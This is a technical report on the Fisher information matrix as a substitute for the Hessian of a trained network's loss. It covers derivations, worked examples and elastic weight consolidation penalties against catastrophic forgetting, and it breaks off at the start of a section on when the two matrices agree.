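# The Fisher information as a stand-in for the Hessian of a trained network, and the penalties against forgetting built on it

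## Loss, curvature and forgetting: the ideas needed

The Fisher information measures how much information an observation provides about the unknown parameters of the distribution it came from. For a model with many parameters, it is a matrix. Near the parameter values that fit the data best, this matrix is often close to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss rises as the parameters move away from those values. Researchers often use the Fisher instead of the Hessian because it needs only first derivatives, while the Hessian of a neural network is very hard to compute.

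One use of the Fisher is in continual learning, where one network learns a series of tasks in turn. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) for this problem. EWC uses the Fisher to condense an old task into a penalty on moving the network's weights, so that the network can train on a new task without the old data. For this to work, two separate conditions have to hold. The Fisher has to be a good estimate of the Hessian, and the Hessian has to be the right measure of what to protect.

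### A network as a model of probabilities

A neural network computes an output $f(x,\theta)$ from an input $x$ and a long list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, its weights. Let $d$ be how many weights there are. The output fixes a probability distribution over the possible answers $y$, which we write $p_\theta(y|x)$. Training on $N$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ means finding weights that make the observed answers probable, and the usual way is to minimise the negative log-likelihood:

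$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_n|x_n).$$

The two most common losses in machine learning are cases of this formula (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*).

- **Cross-entropy.** A classifier produces one raw number $f_c$ per class, its logits, and sets $p(y=c|f)=e^{f_c}/\sum_i e^{f_i}$, so that $-\log p(y|f) = -f_y+\log\sum_i e^{f_i}$.
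- **Squared error.** A regression model treats $y$ as Gaussian with mean $f$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, so that $-\log p(y|f) = (y-f)^2/(2\sigma^2)+\text{constant}$.

A language model falls under the first case, since it is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). One can also go from a loss to a distribution. For a loss $\ell(y,z)$ on an answer $y$ and a network output $z$, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) defines a distribution over $y$ proportional to $e^{-\ell(y,z)}$. This works whenever $e^{-\ell(y,z)}$ has the same finite integral over $y$ for every $z$, so many losses that weren't designed with probabilities in mind also have a probabilistic interpretation.

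### The shape of the loss near a minimum

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one for each of the $d$ weights. The Hessian $H$ is the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives, with entries $H_{ij}=\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j$. Its diagonal entries give the curvature of the loss along each weight, and its off-diagonal entries give the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves.

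Together they give the second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss after a small displacement $\delta$ of the weights:

$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+\nabla L(\theta)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The terms it leaves out are of third order and higher in $\delta$. At a minimum $\theta^*$ the middle term disappears. If any component of the gradient were not zero there, a small step against it would lower the loss, and $\theta^*$ would not be a minimum. What remains is

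$$L(\theta^*+\delta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

a bowl with its lowest point at $\theta^*$ and a shape that depends on $H$ alone. Suppose a network has two weights, with curvatures 100 and 1 and no interaction between them. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by $\tfrac12\cdot100\cdot0.01=0.5$. The same move in the second raises it by 0.005.

In a real network, the axes of the bowl rarely line up with individual weights. They are the Hessian's $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along its eigenvector. A large positive eigenvalue means the bowl is steep in that direction, and one near zero means it is almost flat. A negative eigenvalue means the surface curves downwards in that direction, so it is not a bowl.

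Experiments have to establish how far from the expansion point the quadratic approximation holds. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a language model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens and saved a copy after every tenth of training. From each copy they trained for another tenth, replacing the loss with its quadratic expansion around that copy. They took the curvature from the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that ignores the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the weights. They measured how long the expansion predicted the true fall in the loss to within 10%. With 64 sequences per update, the expansion taken halfway through training failed almost at once. The one taken at the 90% mark held for 8.4% of the full training run, out of a possible 10%.

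That is encouraging for penalties against forgetting, which expand the loss around the weights at the end of training. But it is limited evidence, because Meterez and colleagues kept training on the same kind of data, and a second task can push the weights further and in other directions.

### The score, the Fisher and the empirical Fisher

The score is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to an answer:

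$$s(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x).$$

For a training pair it is minus the gradient of that example's loss. The Fisher averages the outer product of the score with itself, a $d\times d$ matrix with entries $s_i s_j$:

$$F(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y|x_n)}\left[s(x_n,y)\,s(x_n,y)^\top\right].$$

The empirical Fisher has almost the same formula:

$$\tilde F(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}s(x_n,y_n)\,s(x_n,y_n)^\top.$$

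The Fisher and the empirical Fisher differ only in where the labels come from. Suppose a network is shown a handwritten seven and gives probability 0.7 to seven, 0.2 to one and 0.1 to nine. The Fisher uses three gradients, one for each of these labels, and weights their outer products by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The empirical Fisher uses only the gradient for "seven", the label in the training set.

Kunstner and colleagues point out that authors closer to statistics often use "empirical Fisher" for the first formula, because its inputs are a sample, while machine-learning authors reserve the term for the second. This report uses the term in the machine-learning sense.

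The Fisher $F$ also measures how fast the model's predictions change as the weights move. Martens shows this by expanding the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model after a small displacement $\delta$ of the weights and the model before it. The leading term is $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. The Hessian $H$ instead measures how fast the loss changes, and a separate derivation is needed to show why the two should be nearly equal in a well-trained network.

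Papers also differ in scale. Kunstner and colleagues define both matrices as sums over the training set, while Martens divides by the number of examples, as does van de Ven (2025) in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. Below, as in the formulas above, $F$ is a per-example average. The summed loss $N\,L(\theta)$ has Hessian $NH$, so its curvature is about $NF$ where $F$ is close to $H$. A penalty strength copied from a paper that uses one convention into code that uses the other will be off by a factor of $N$, which is 50,000 for a training set of 50,000 examples.

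### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on a task A moves the weights to a point where the loss on A is low. If training then continues on a task B alone, nothing keeps the weights in the low-loss region around that point, so some forgetting is to be expected. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, recall that Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the forgetting might be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on the old task could largely cancel out.

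Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes their best-known experiment. They taught a small network the 17 "ones" addition facts, 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+2 up to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they taught it the "twos" facts. Within five learning trials on the twos, its score on the ones had dropped to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs after a first also forget, but gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to call the effect catastrophic.

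A network can forget an old task even when it has room for both, since, as van de Ven and colleagues explain, the same network can learn both tasks if it sees their examples mixed together. In French's explanation, the new solution lies at a different point in weight space, and that space contains "weight cliffs", places where even a short move wrecks what the network learned before. In terms of curvature, these are places where the old task's loss curves steeply upward.

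Much larger networks also forget, to varying degrees. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites Luo and colleagues (2025), who found a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after continual fine-tuning, and Haque (2025), who found that some language models degraded sharply while others barely changed. But in *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), large pretrained models that control robots from images and instructions forgot little when they learned tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards. Forgetting returned when the researchers switched to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded actions.

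A low score on the old task does not always mean that the knowledge is gone. French describes a test, introduced by Hetherington and Seidenberg, that measures how long a network takes to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have lost everything could often recover it quickly, though later work found cases of more severe forgetting. This difference matters when judging a penalty on the weights, because the penalty prevents movement without distinguishing harmful changes from those that a little retraining would undo.

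### Storing a bowl instead of the data

The direct way to prevent forgetting is replay, which keeps the old examples and mixes them into the new training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks. Replay is also impossible when the old data are unavailable, and *A Deafening Silence* (2026) notes that whoever continues training a language model often cannot access the original training data.

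The Taylor expansion suggests a substitute for task A's examples. If the loss on task A is quadratic with a minimum at $\theta_A^*$, then $\theta_A^*$ and the Hessian $H_A$ at that point determine the loss up to a constant, which has no effect on training. We can then discard the examples and add $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_A^*)^\top H_A(\theta-\theta_A^*)$ to the loss on task B. The storage this requires depends on the number of weights, not the number of examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare such a penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. EWC takes the stiffness from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.

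This helps only if good weights for B exist near $\theta_A^*$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that they probably do, because a network with far more weights than it needs has many settings that perform equally well. Measured Hessians give this argument some support. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports a large concentration of Hessian eigenvalues at zero for an image classifier with 28 million weights and 50,000 training examples. Small moves along the corresponding directions hardly raise the old loss, so the weights have room to change. Whether these include the directions that B needs depends on the two tasks.

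### Why not compute the Hessian itself

The first obstacle to using the Hessian is its size, since a network with $d$ weights has a Hessian with $d^2$ entries. For the 150-million-weight model of Meterez and colleagues, that is about $2\times10^{16}$ numbers, or roughly 90 petabytes at four bytes each.

There is a way to work with $H$ without ever writing it down. The product of $H$ with a vector $v$ is the rate at which the gradient changes along $v$, so two gradient computations at nearby points are enough to approximate it:

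$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small step. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used such products to estimate the distribution of eigenvalues for an open-weight OpenAI language model with 120 billion weights. So the Hessian of a very large network is no longer out of reach. But each product gives only one combination of its columns, and recovering every entry exactly would take one product per weight. Even a detailed picture of the eigenvalues is expensive. To get one for a single saved copy of their model, Meterez and colleagues computed 1,200 products and kept about 750 gigabytes of intermediate vectors spread over 16 graphics processors. A penalty needs something cheaper that it can store and evaluate at every training step.

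The second obstacle is that $H$ can have negative eigenvalues unless training ends at an exact minimum, which it seldom does. The 28-million-weight classifier still had them after hundreds of passes through its training data. Granziol and Juarev found extremely large ones in the 120-billion-weight model. They treat this result as only indicative, because they measured it on a small public text collection and do not know what data OpenAI trained on. Negative eigenvalues seem to shrink in size as the fit improves. In *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019), a network with 6,220 weights learned 500 handwritten digits, and the sum of its negative eigenvalues was proportional to the training loss.

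Along a direction with negative curvature, say $-1$, the penalty is $-\tfrac12\delta^2$, which falls without limit as $\delta$ grows, so training on task B could lower the total loss by moving the weights further and further from where task A left them. Martens describes the same failure in optimisation methods that rely on the Hessian, where a quadratic model with negative curvature has no lowest point and the computed steps become huge and useless.

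The Fisher avoids this because, for any direction $v$, the quantity $v^\top Fv$ is an average of the squares $(s^\top v)^2$ and so cannot be negative. It also needs only the first derivatives that ordinary training already computes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give both properties as reasons for choosing it, and add a third, that it is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss near a minimum. Unlike the first two properties, this equivalence holds only under conditions on the model and on how well it fits the data.

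## How the Fisher information enters the Hessian of a training loss

The Hessian consists of second derivatives and the Fisher of products of first derivatives, but the two are related because the model's output probabilities must sum to one. This constraint makes the Fisher equal to the Hessian that the training loss would have, on average, if the model itself had produced the training labels.

### Probabilities that sum to one

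Take one input $x$ and a finite set of possible answers, as in classification. Whatever the weights are,

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y|x)=1.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the weights, so all derivatives of the left-hand side are zero. Differentiating once and then again gives

$$\sum_y\nabla p_\theta(y|x)=0,\qquad \sum_y\nabla^2 p_\theta(y|x)=0,$$

where $\nabla^2 p$ is the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives of a probability. The score is $s=\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, so $\nabla p=p\,s$. Putting this into the first equation gives $\sum_y p\,s=0$. The score therefore averages to zero when the labels come from the model.

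To bring in second derivatives, differentiate $\nabla p/p$ with the quotient rule:

$$\nabla^2\log p=\frac{\nabla^2p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p\,\nabla p^\top}{p^2}=\frac{\nabla^2p}{p}-s\,s^\top.$$

Now average both sides over labels that the model generates, which means multiplying by $p$ and summing over $y$. In the term $\nabla^2p/p$ the two factors of $p$ cancel, leaving $\sum_y\nabla^2p$, which is zero. After a change of sign, what remains is

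$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[-\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y|x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[s\,s^\top\right].$$

Statisticians call this the information matrix equality. The right-hand side, averaged over the training inputs, is the Fisher. The matrix $-\nabla^2\log p$ on the left is the Hessian of the loss on a single example. We can therefore write the Fisher and the Hessian side by side:

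$$F=\frac1N\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y|x_n)}\left[-\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y|x_n)\right],\qquad H=\frac1N\sum_{n}-\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y_n|x_n).$$

Martens uses this pair of formulas to justify treating $F$ as an approximation of $H$. Both average the same second derivatives over the same inputs, but $F$ takes the labels from the model and $H$ takes them from the data. (The paper prints both formulas with an extra minus sign, which is a slip, because its loss is already minus the log-probability.)

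A two-class classifier with a single weight $w$, used directly as the logit of class 1, illustrates the equality. At $w=1.386$, class 1 has probability 0.8. The score is $1-0.8=0.2$ if the label is class 1 and $-0.8$ if it is class 0. Its average under the model is $0.8\cdot0.2-0.2\cdot0.8=0$, and the average of its square, which is the Fisher information, is $0.8\cdot0.04+0.2\cdot0.64=0.16$. The second derivative of the loss is also $0.8\cdot0.2=0.16$ for either label.

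The cancellation depends on sampling the labels from the model. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) point out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that with labels from the dataset, the term $\nabla^2p/p$ does not average to zero, so the empirical Fisher is not in general an average Hessian.

When $y$ is continuous, as in regression, integrals replace the sums, and the argument also requires that the derivative of the integral equal the integral of the derivative. This can fail if the range of possible answers depends on the parameter. *Fisher Information of a Family of Generalized Normal Distributions* (2020) gives the uniform distribution on $[-\theta,\theta]$ as an example. Its density is $1/(2\theta)$, so the score is $-1/\theta$ for every observation and its mean is not zero. The mean squared score is $1/\theta^2$, but the expected negative second derivative is $-1/\theta^2$.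 The two are equal for the Gaussian distribution behind squared error, because its range does not depend on its parameters.

### Curvature from the loss and curvature from the network

The information matrix equality is stated for the model as a single function from weights to probabilities. In a network, the weights determine the outputs $z=f(x,\theta)$ and the outputs determine the loss $\ell(y,z)=-\log p(y|z)$, so the chain rule can separate the curvature that each stage contributes.

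With one weight and one output, the first derivative of $\ell(f(\theta))$ is $\ell'(f)\,f'$. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

$$\ell''(f)\,(f')^2+\ell'(f)\,f''.$$

The part with $\ell''$ comes from the curved loss, and the part with $f''$ comes from the curved network. With many weights and $C$ outputs, the slope $f'$ becomes the Jacobian $J_n$, a $C\times d$ matrix that holds the derivative of every output with respect to every weight for input $x_n$. The Hessian is then

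$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_nJ_n^\top M_nJ_n}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n\sum_{c=1}^{C}r_{n,c}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_c(x_n,\theta)}_{R}.$$

Here $M_n$ is the $C\times C$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $r_{n,c}=\partial\ell/\partial z_c$ is the slope of the loss with respect to output $c$. For the two common losses this slope is a prediction error. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $R$ is the residual term.

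The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is also the exact Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its tangent at the current weights, $f(x,\theta)+J(\theta'-\theta)$. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial on a method that approximates curvature matrices, derives it this way. The linearized network has zero second derivatives, so the residual term $R$ disappears. When the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, $v^\top Gv$ is an average of non-negative numbers $(J_nv)^\top M_n(J_nv)$, so any negative curvature in $H$ must come from $R$.

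The Fisher also splits along the chain rule. The score with respect to the weights is $s=J_n^\top u$, where $u=\nabla_z\log p(y|z)$ is the score with respect to the outputs. The Jacobian does not depend on the label, so it moves outside the average over labels:

$$F=\frac1N\sum_nJ_n^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|z_n)}\left[u\,u^\top\right]J_n=\frac1N\sum_nJ_n^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|z_n)}\left[-\nabla_z^2\log p(y|z_n)\right]J_n.$$

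The last step uses the information matrix equality again, with derivatives taken with respect to the outputs instead of the weights. $F$ and $G$ have the same outer factors. The middle factor of $G$ is the curvature of the loss at the training label, and the middle factor of $F$ is the average of that curvature over labels drawn from the model. If the curvature is the same for every label, $F=G$.

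This is the case for a large group of distributions, the exponential families, when the network's outputs are what statisticians call their natural parameters. The log-probability then has the form

$$\log p(y|z)=z^\top T(y)-\log Z(z)+\log h(y),$$

where $T(y)$ is a vector computed from the answer, $Z(z)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $h(y)$ does not involve the outputs. The label and the outputs meet only in $z^\top T(y)$, which is linear in $z$ and so has no second derivative. The curvature is the second derivative of $\log Z$, whatever the label. Martens proved the equality $F=G$ at this level of generality, and Kunstner and colleagues restate it as their first proposition. Strictly, the exponential form is sufficient but not necessary. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) states the condition as the Hessian of the loss with respect to the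 outputs being constant in $y$.

$F$ equals $G$ exactly at any weights, trained or untrained, so the only approximation in replacing $H$ with $F$ is dropping $R$. Averaged over labels drawn from the model, $R$ is zero, because the slopes $r_{n,c}$ are the components of $-u$, which averages to zero over those labels, and $\nabla^2_\theta f_c$ does not depend on the labels. The average of $H$ is then $G$, which gives a second derivation of the information matrix equality. Engineers use the same fact when they infer the hidden properties of a structure from measurements. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that the residual term vanishes in expectation if the assumed Gaussian model is correct and the data come from the same parameters at which the Hessian is evaluated. With real labels, $R$ is small when the prediction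 errors are small or cancel out.

### Squared error and softmax cross-entropy

For squared error with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the loss is $\ell=\|y-z\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Its slope with respect to the outputs is $(z-y)/\sigma^2$, and its second derivative is $1/\sigma^2$ along each output and zero between outputs. The matrices are

$$F=G=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_nJ_n^\top J_n,\qquad R=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_n\sum_c\left(f_c(x_n,\theta)-y_{n,c}\right)\nabla^2_\theta f_c(x_n,\theta).$$

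The targets appear in $R$ but not in $F$. The scale of $F$ depends on the assumed noise variance, so it changes if the loss omits the factor $\tfrac12$. PyTorch's squared-error loss omits this factor, so when summed over outputs it has second derivative 2 in each output, which corresponds to a noise variance of $\tfrac12$.

In the softmax cross-entropy loss, $-z_y+\log\sum_ie^{z_i}$, the label enters only through $-z_y$, which is linear. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to $z_i$ gives the probability $p_i$, and differentiating once more gives

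$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i}=p_i-p_i^2,\qquad\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}=-p_ip_j\quad(i\neq j).$$

As a matrix, this is $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, where $\operatorname{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $p_n$ for the probabilities on input $x_n$,

$$F=G=\frac1N\sum_nJ_n^\top\left(\operatorname{diag}(p_n)-p_np_n^\top\right)J_n.$$

The slopes in the residual term are $p_c-1$ for the correct class and $p_c$ for each of the others.

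The handwritten seven from the previous section, with probability 0.7 for seven, 0.2 for one and 0.1 for nine, has the middle factor

$$\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.21&-0.14&-0.07\\-0.14&0.16&-0.02\\-0.07&-0.02&0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

The definition of the Fisher gives the same numbers. The score with respect to the logits is $(0.3,-0.2,-0.1)$ for the label "seven", $(-0.7,0.8,-0.1)$ for "one" and $(-0.7,-0.2,0.9)$ for "nine". The top-left entry is the probability-weighted sum of the squared first components, $0.7\cdot0.09+0.2\cdot0.49+0.1\cdot0.49=0.21$. Each row of the matrix sums to zero because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. All the entries shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain of one answer, so inputs it classifies with great confidence add little to the Fisher.

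*Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks* (Pascanu and Bengio, 2013) covers both softmax outputs and outputs for separate yes-or-no questions. In the yes-or-no case, the middle factor is diagonal, with entries $p_c(1-p_c)$.

### Where the network ends and the loss begins

The Gauss-Newton matrix depends on which part of the computation counts as the network and which as the loss. In an extreme example from Kunstner and colleagues, the weights themselves are treated as the output and the whole network is part of the loss. Nothing is then left to linearise, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is the full Hessian.

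A more practical case is the softmax, which programmers often treat as the last layer of the network, so that the outputs are probabilities instead of logits. In the one-weight classifier above, with probability 0.8 for class 1, the true curvature of the loss is 0.16 for either label, and so is the Fisher. If we treat the probability as the output and the label is class 1, the slope of the probability with respect to the weight is 0.16 and the second derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/0.64$, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is $0.16^2/0.64=0.04$. The residual term contributes the other 0.12. If the label is class 0, the Gauss-Newton matrix is 0.64. Keeping the softmax inside the loss, as Martens recommends following earlier work by Schraudolph, gives 0.16 for both labels and makes $F=G$.

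Some losses have no convenient place for the split. Martens considers a network that predicts both the mean $\mu$ of a Gaussian and the logarithm $\gamma$ of its variance. For a target $y$, the Hessian of the loss with respect to these two outputs is

$$e^{-\gamma}\begin{pmatrix}1&y-\mu\\y-\mu&\tfrac12(y-\mu)^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle factor's determinant is negative whenever $y\neq\mu$, so one eigenvalue is negative. With $\mu=\gamma=0$ and $y=2$, the eigenvalues are about 3.56 and $-0.56$. A matrix built from this factor can have negative curvature, which removes the main reason for preferring Gauss-Newton to the Hessian. The Fisher instead averages the factor over $y$ drawn from the model, where $y-\mu$ has mean zero and its square has mean $e^\gamma$. At $\mu=\gamma=0$, the average is diagonal with entries 1 and $\tfrac12$. Martens proposes using the Fisher directly in such cases,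 or first converting the outputs to the natural parameters $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$. Both give the same curvature matrix over the weights.

### Fisher scoring

Statisticians used the Fisher in place of the Hessian before machine-learning researchers did. To maximise a likelihood by Newton's method, one repeatedly solves for the lowest point of the local quadratic approximation, which takes the inverse of the Hessian. Fisher scoring, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, puts the expected Hessian in its place. In the notation used here, each step is

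$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-F(\theta_k)^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta_k).$$

Statistics textbooks call $NH$ the observed information and $NF$ the expected information. In logistic regression, the logits are linear in the weights, so their second derivatives are zero. Then $R=0$ and $H=F$ at every $\theta$, so Fisher scoring and Newton's method take the same steps.

Kunstner and colleagues also trace the Gauss-Newton result to this literature. In machine learning, Heskes showed it for squared error in 2000, Pascanu and Bengio for the usual classification losses, and Martens for exponential families in general, but work on Fisher scoring had established it earlier. Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s, uses the same matrix inverse, but Amari's aim was to measure each step by the change in the model's predictions, not to approximate the Hessian.

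### Keeping the old predictions or the old loss

The link between $F$ and the Kullback-Leibler divergence also follows from the information matrix equality. Hold the old weights $\theta$ fixed, let $\theta'$ be the new ones, and average the divergence between their predictions over the training inputs:

$$D(\theta')=\frac1N\sum_n\sum_yp_\theta(y|x_n)\left[\log p_\theta(y|x_n)-\log p_{\theta'}(y|x_n)\right].$$

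Only the last logarithm depends on $\theta'$. The gradient of $D$ is therefore minus the average of $\nabla\log p_{\theta'}$ over labels from the old model, and at $\theta'=\theta$ this is minus the average score, which is zero. Differentiating twice gives the average of $-\nabla^2\log p_{\theta'}$ over the same labels. At $\theta'=\theta$, by the information matrix equality, this is $F$. The value of $D$ at that point is zero too, so

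$$D(\theta+\delta)=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta+\text{terms of third order and higher}.$$

$F$ is the exact Hessian of the divergence at any weights $\theta$, including randomly chosen ones, because every model has zero divergence from itself. The argument does not require $\theta$ to be a minimum of the training loss. Measuring from the new predictions to the old ones gives a different divergence with the same leading term.

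The loss behaves differently. Near the same weights,

$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx\nabla L(\theta)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(F+R)\,\delta$$

for the losses with $F=G$. The change in the loss and the divergence $D$ agree to second order when the gradient and the residual term are both zero. Otherwise they measure different things. The divergence is never negative, so it counts a change that corrects an old mistake as a cost. The loss counts it as a gain. Pascanu and Bengio stress that, although one can read $F$ as an expected Hessian, "it is not the Hessian of the cost", and that it does not depend on the prediction error.

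Squared error makes the contrast easy to see, because the divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means, as *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) notes. The two quantities are

$$L(\theta')=\frac{1}{2N\sigma^2}\sum_n\|y_n-f(x_n,\theta')\|^2+\text{constant},\qquad D(\theta')=\frac{1}{2N\sigma^2}\sum_n\|f(x_n,\theta)-f(x_n,\theta')\|^2.$$

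$D$ is $L$ with each target replaced by the old network's prediction. If the old network predicted 3 where the target was 5, a penalty built on $D$ keeps the prediction near 3.

Chaudhry and colleagues use the divergence to explain EWC. They require the new network's predictions to stay close to the old ones, replace the divergence with its quadratic approximation, and keep only the diagonal of $F$. For two tasks, the resulting penalty is identical to EWC's, though in practice they compute it with the empirical Fisher. Van de Ven gives a similar reason for using the diagonal to measure importance, since it measures how much the output changes when a single weight changes slightly.

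This account of EWC, unlike the one based on the Hessian, does not assume that training reached a minimum. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because the penalty protects the old network's behaviour, including its errors. This matters little if the network performed well on the old task. If training stopped early, the penalty discourages some changes that would have improved the network's performance on that task.

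Since $D$ involves no targets, one can estimate $F$ from unlabelled inputs, as Pascanu and Bengio propose. $D$ also does not depend on how one parameterises the model. If we rewrite the weights as smooth functions $\theta=h(\phi)$ of new variables, with Jacobian $B$, the Fisher becomes $B^\top FB$, and the quadratic approximation to $D$ stays the same for a given small change in the predictions. The Hessian becomes $B^\top HB$ plus the gradient components of the loss multiplied by second derivatives of $h$, a term that vanishes only where the gradient does. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) builds a continual-learning method on the Fisher's invariance and its link to the divergence.

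### A network with two weights

The smallest network with more than one layer has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input by both, so that $f=abx$. Give it two training examples with the same input $x=1$ and the targets 0.5 and 1.5, assume unit noise variance, and set $a=b=1$. The network predicts 1, the mean of the two targets. The loss is

$$L=\tfrac14\left[(0.5-ab)^2+(1.5-ab)^2\right]=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2+0.125,$$

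leaving out the constant from the Gaussian. It is lowest wherever $ab=1$, so the network is at a minimum.

The derivatives of the output are $\partial f/\partial a=b=1$ and $\partial f/\partial b=a=1$, so the Jacobian is $(1,\,1)$ for both examples. The second derivatives of $f$ are zero for $a$ alone and for $b$ alone, and 1 for the pair. Hence

$$F=G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\frac{0.5+(-0.5)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=0,\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

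The Fisher and the Hessian are equal although the network fits neither example exactly. Its errors, prediction minus target, are $0.5$ and $-0.5$, and their contributions to the Hessian cancel because the second derivatives of the output are the same for both examples. Their eigenvalues are 2, for moving both weights in the same direction, and 0, for raising one and lowering the other, which leaves the product nearly unchanged.

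Now keep the weights and lower both targets by 0.4, to 0.1 and 1.1, so that their mean is 0.6. The Fisher does not change, because the predictions have not changed. The errors become 0.9 and $-0.1$, with a mean of 0.4, and the Hessian becomes

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+0.4\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.4\\1.4&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2.4 and $-0.4$. The weights are no longer at a minimum, and the gradient is $(0.4,\,0.4)$. The table compares three small moves away from $a=b=1$ under these lower targets.

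| New weights | New prediction | Change in loss | Divergence from old predictions | $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.9,\ b=0.9$ | 0.81 | −0.058 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| $a=1.1,\ b=1.1$ | 1.21 | +0.106 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| $a=1.1,\ b=0.9$ | 0.99 | −0.004 | 0.00005 | 0 |

Shrinking both weights improves the fit and growing both makes it worse, but the Fisher penalty is 0.020 either way. The penalty estimates the divergence well. As an estimate of the change in the loss, it has the wrong sign when the weights shrink and is about five times too small when they grow. With the original targets, the change in the loss equals the divergence for a move of any size, because the mean target is then the old prediction.

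In the third row, the weights move along the direction of negative curvature, with $a$ increasing and $b$ decreasing by the same amount $t$. The quadratic approximation built on $H$ keeps falling as $t$ grows, but the true loss, $\tfrac12(0.4-t^2)^2$ plus a constant, reaches its lowest value at $t\approx0.63$ and then rises.

The two-weight network in the example has only linear units, but its residual term is still 0.4 off the diagonal. The output is linear in each weight separately, but it contains the product of weights from different layers, which has a nonzero mixed second derivative. The example therefore corrects a claim in Martens's paper that networks built from piecewise linear units, such as the ReLU (which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero), have no curvature of their own almost everywhere, so that $H=G$.

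The claim does hold for the diagonal in a ReLU network whose layers each have their own weights. The output of such a network is piecewise linear in any single weight, so the residual term contributes nothing to the diagonal except at the kinks where a unit switches on or off. In the example, the diagonal entries of $H$ and $F$ are 1 before and after the targets change. EWC stores only the diagonal, so for these networks its coefficients match those of the Hessian even when the fit is poor. The two matrices differ in their off-diagonal entries, which describe interactions between weights and which EWC discards. Networks with smooth units, or with the attention and normalisation layers of language models, lack this property because their outputs can curve as a single weight changes.

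## When the Fisher is close to the Hessian of a trained network

For squared error and cross-entropy, the Hessian is the Fisher plus the residual term:

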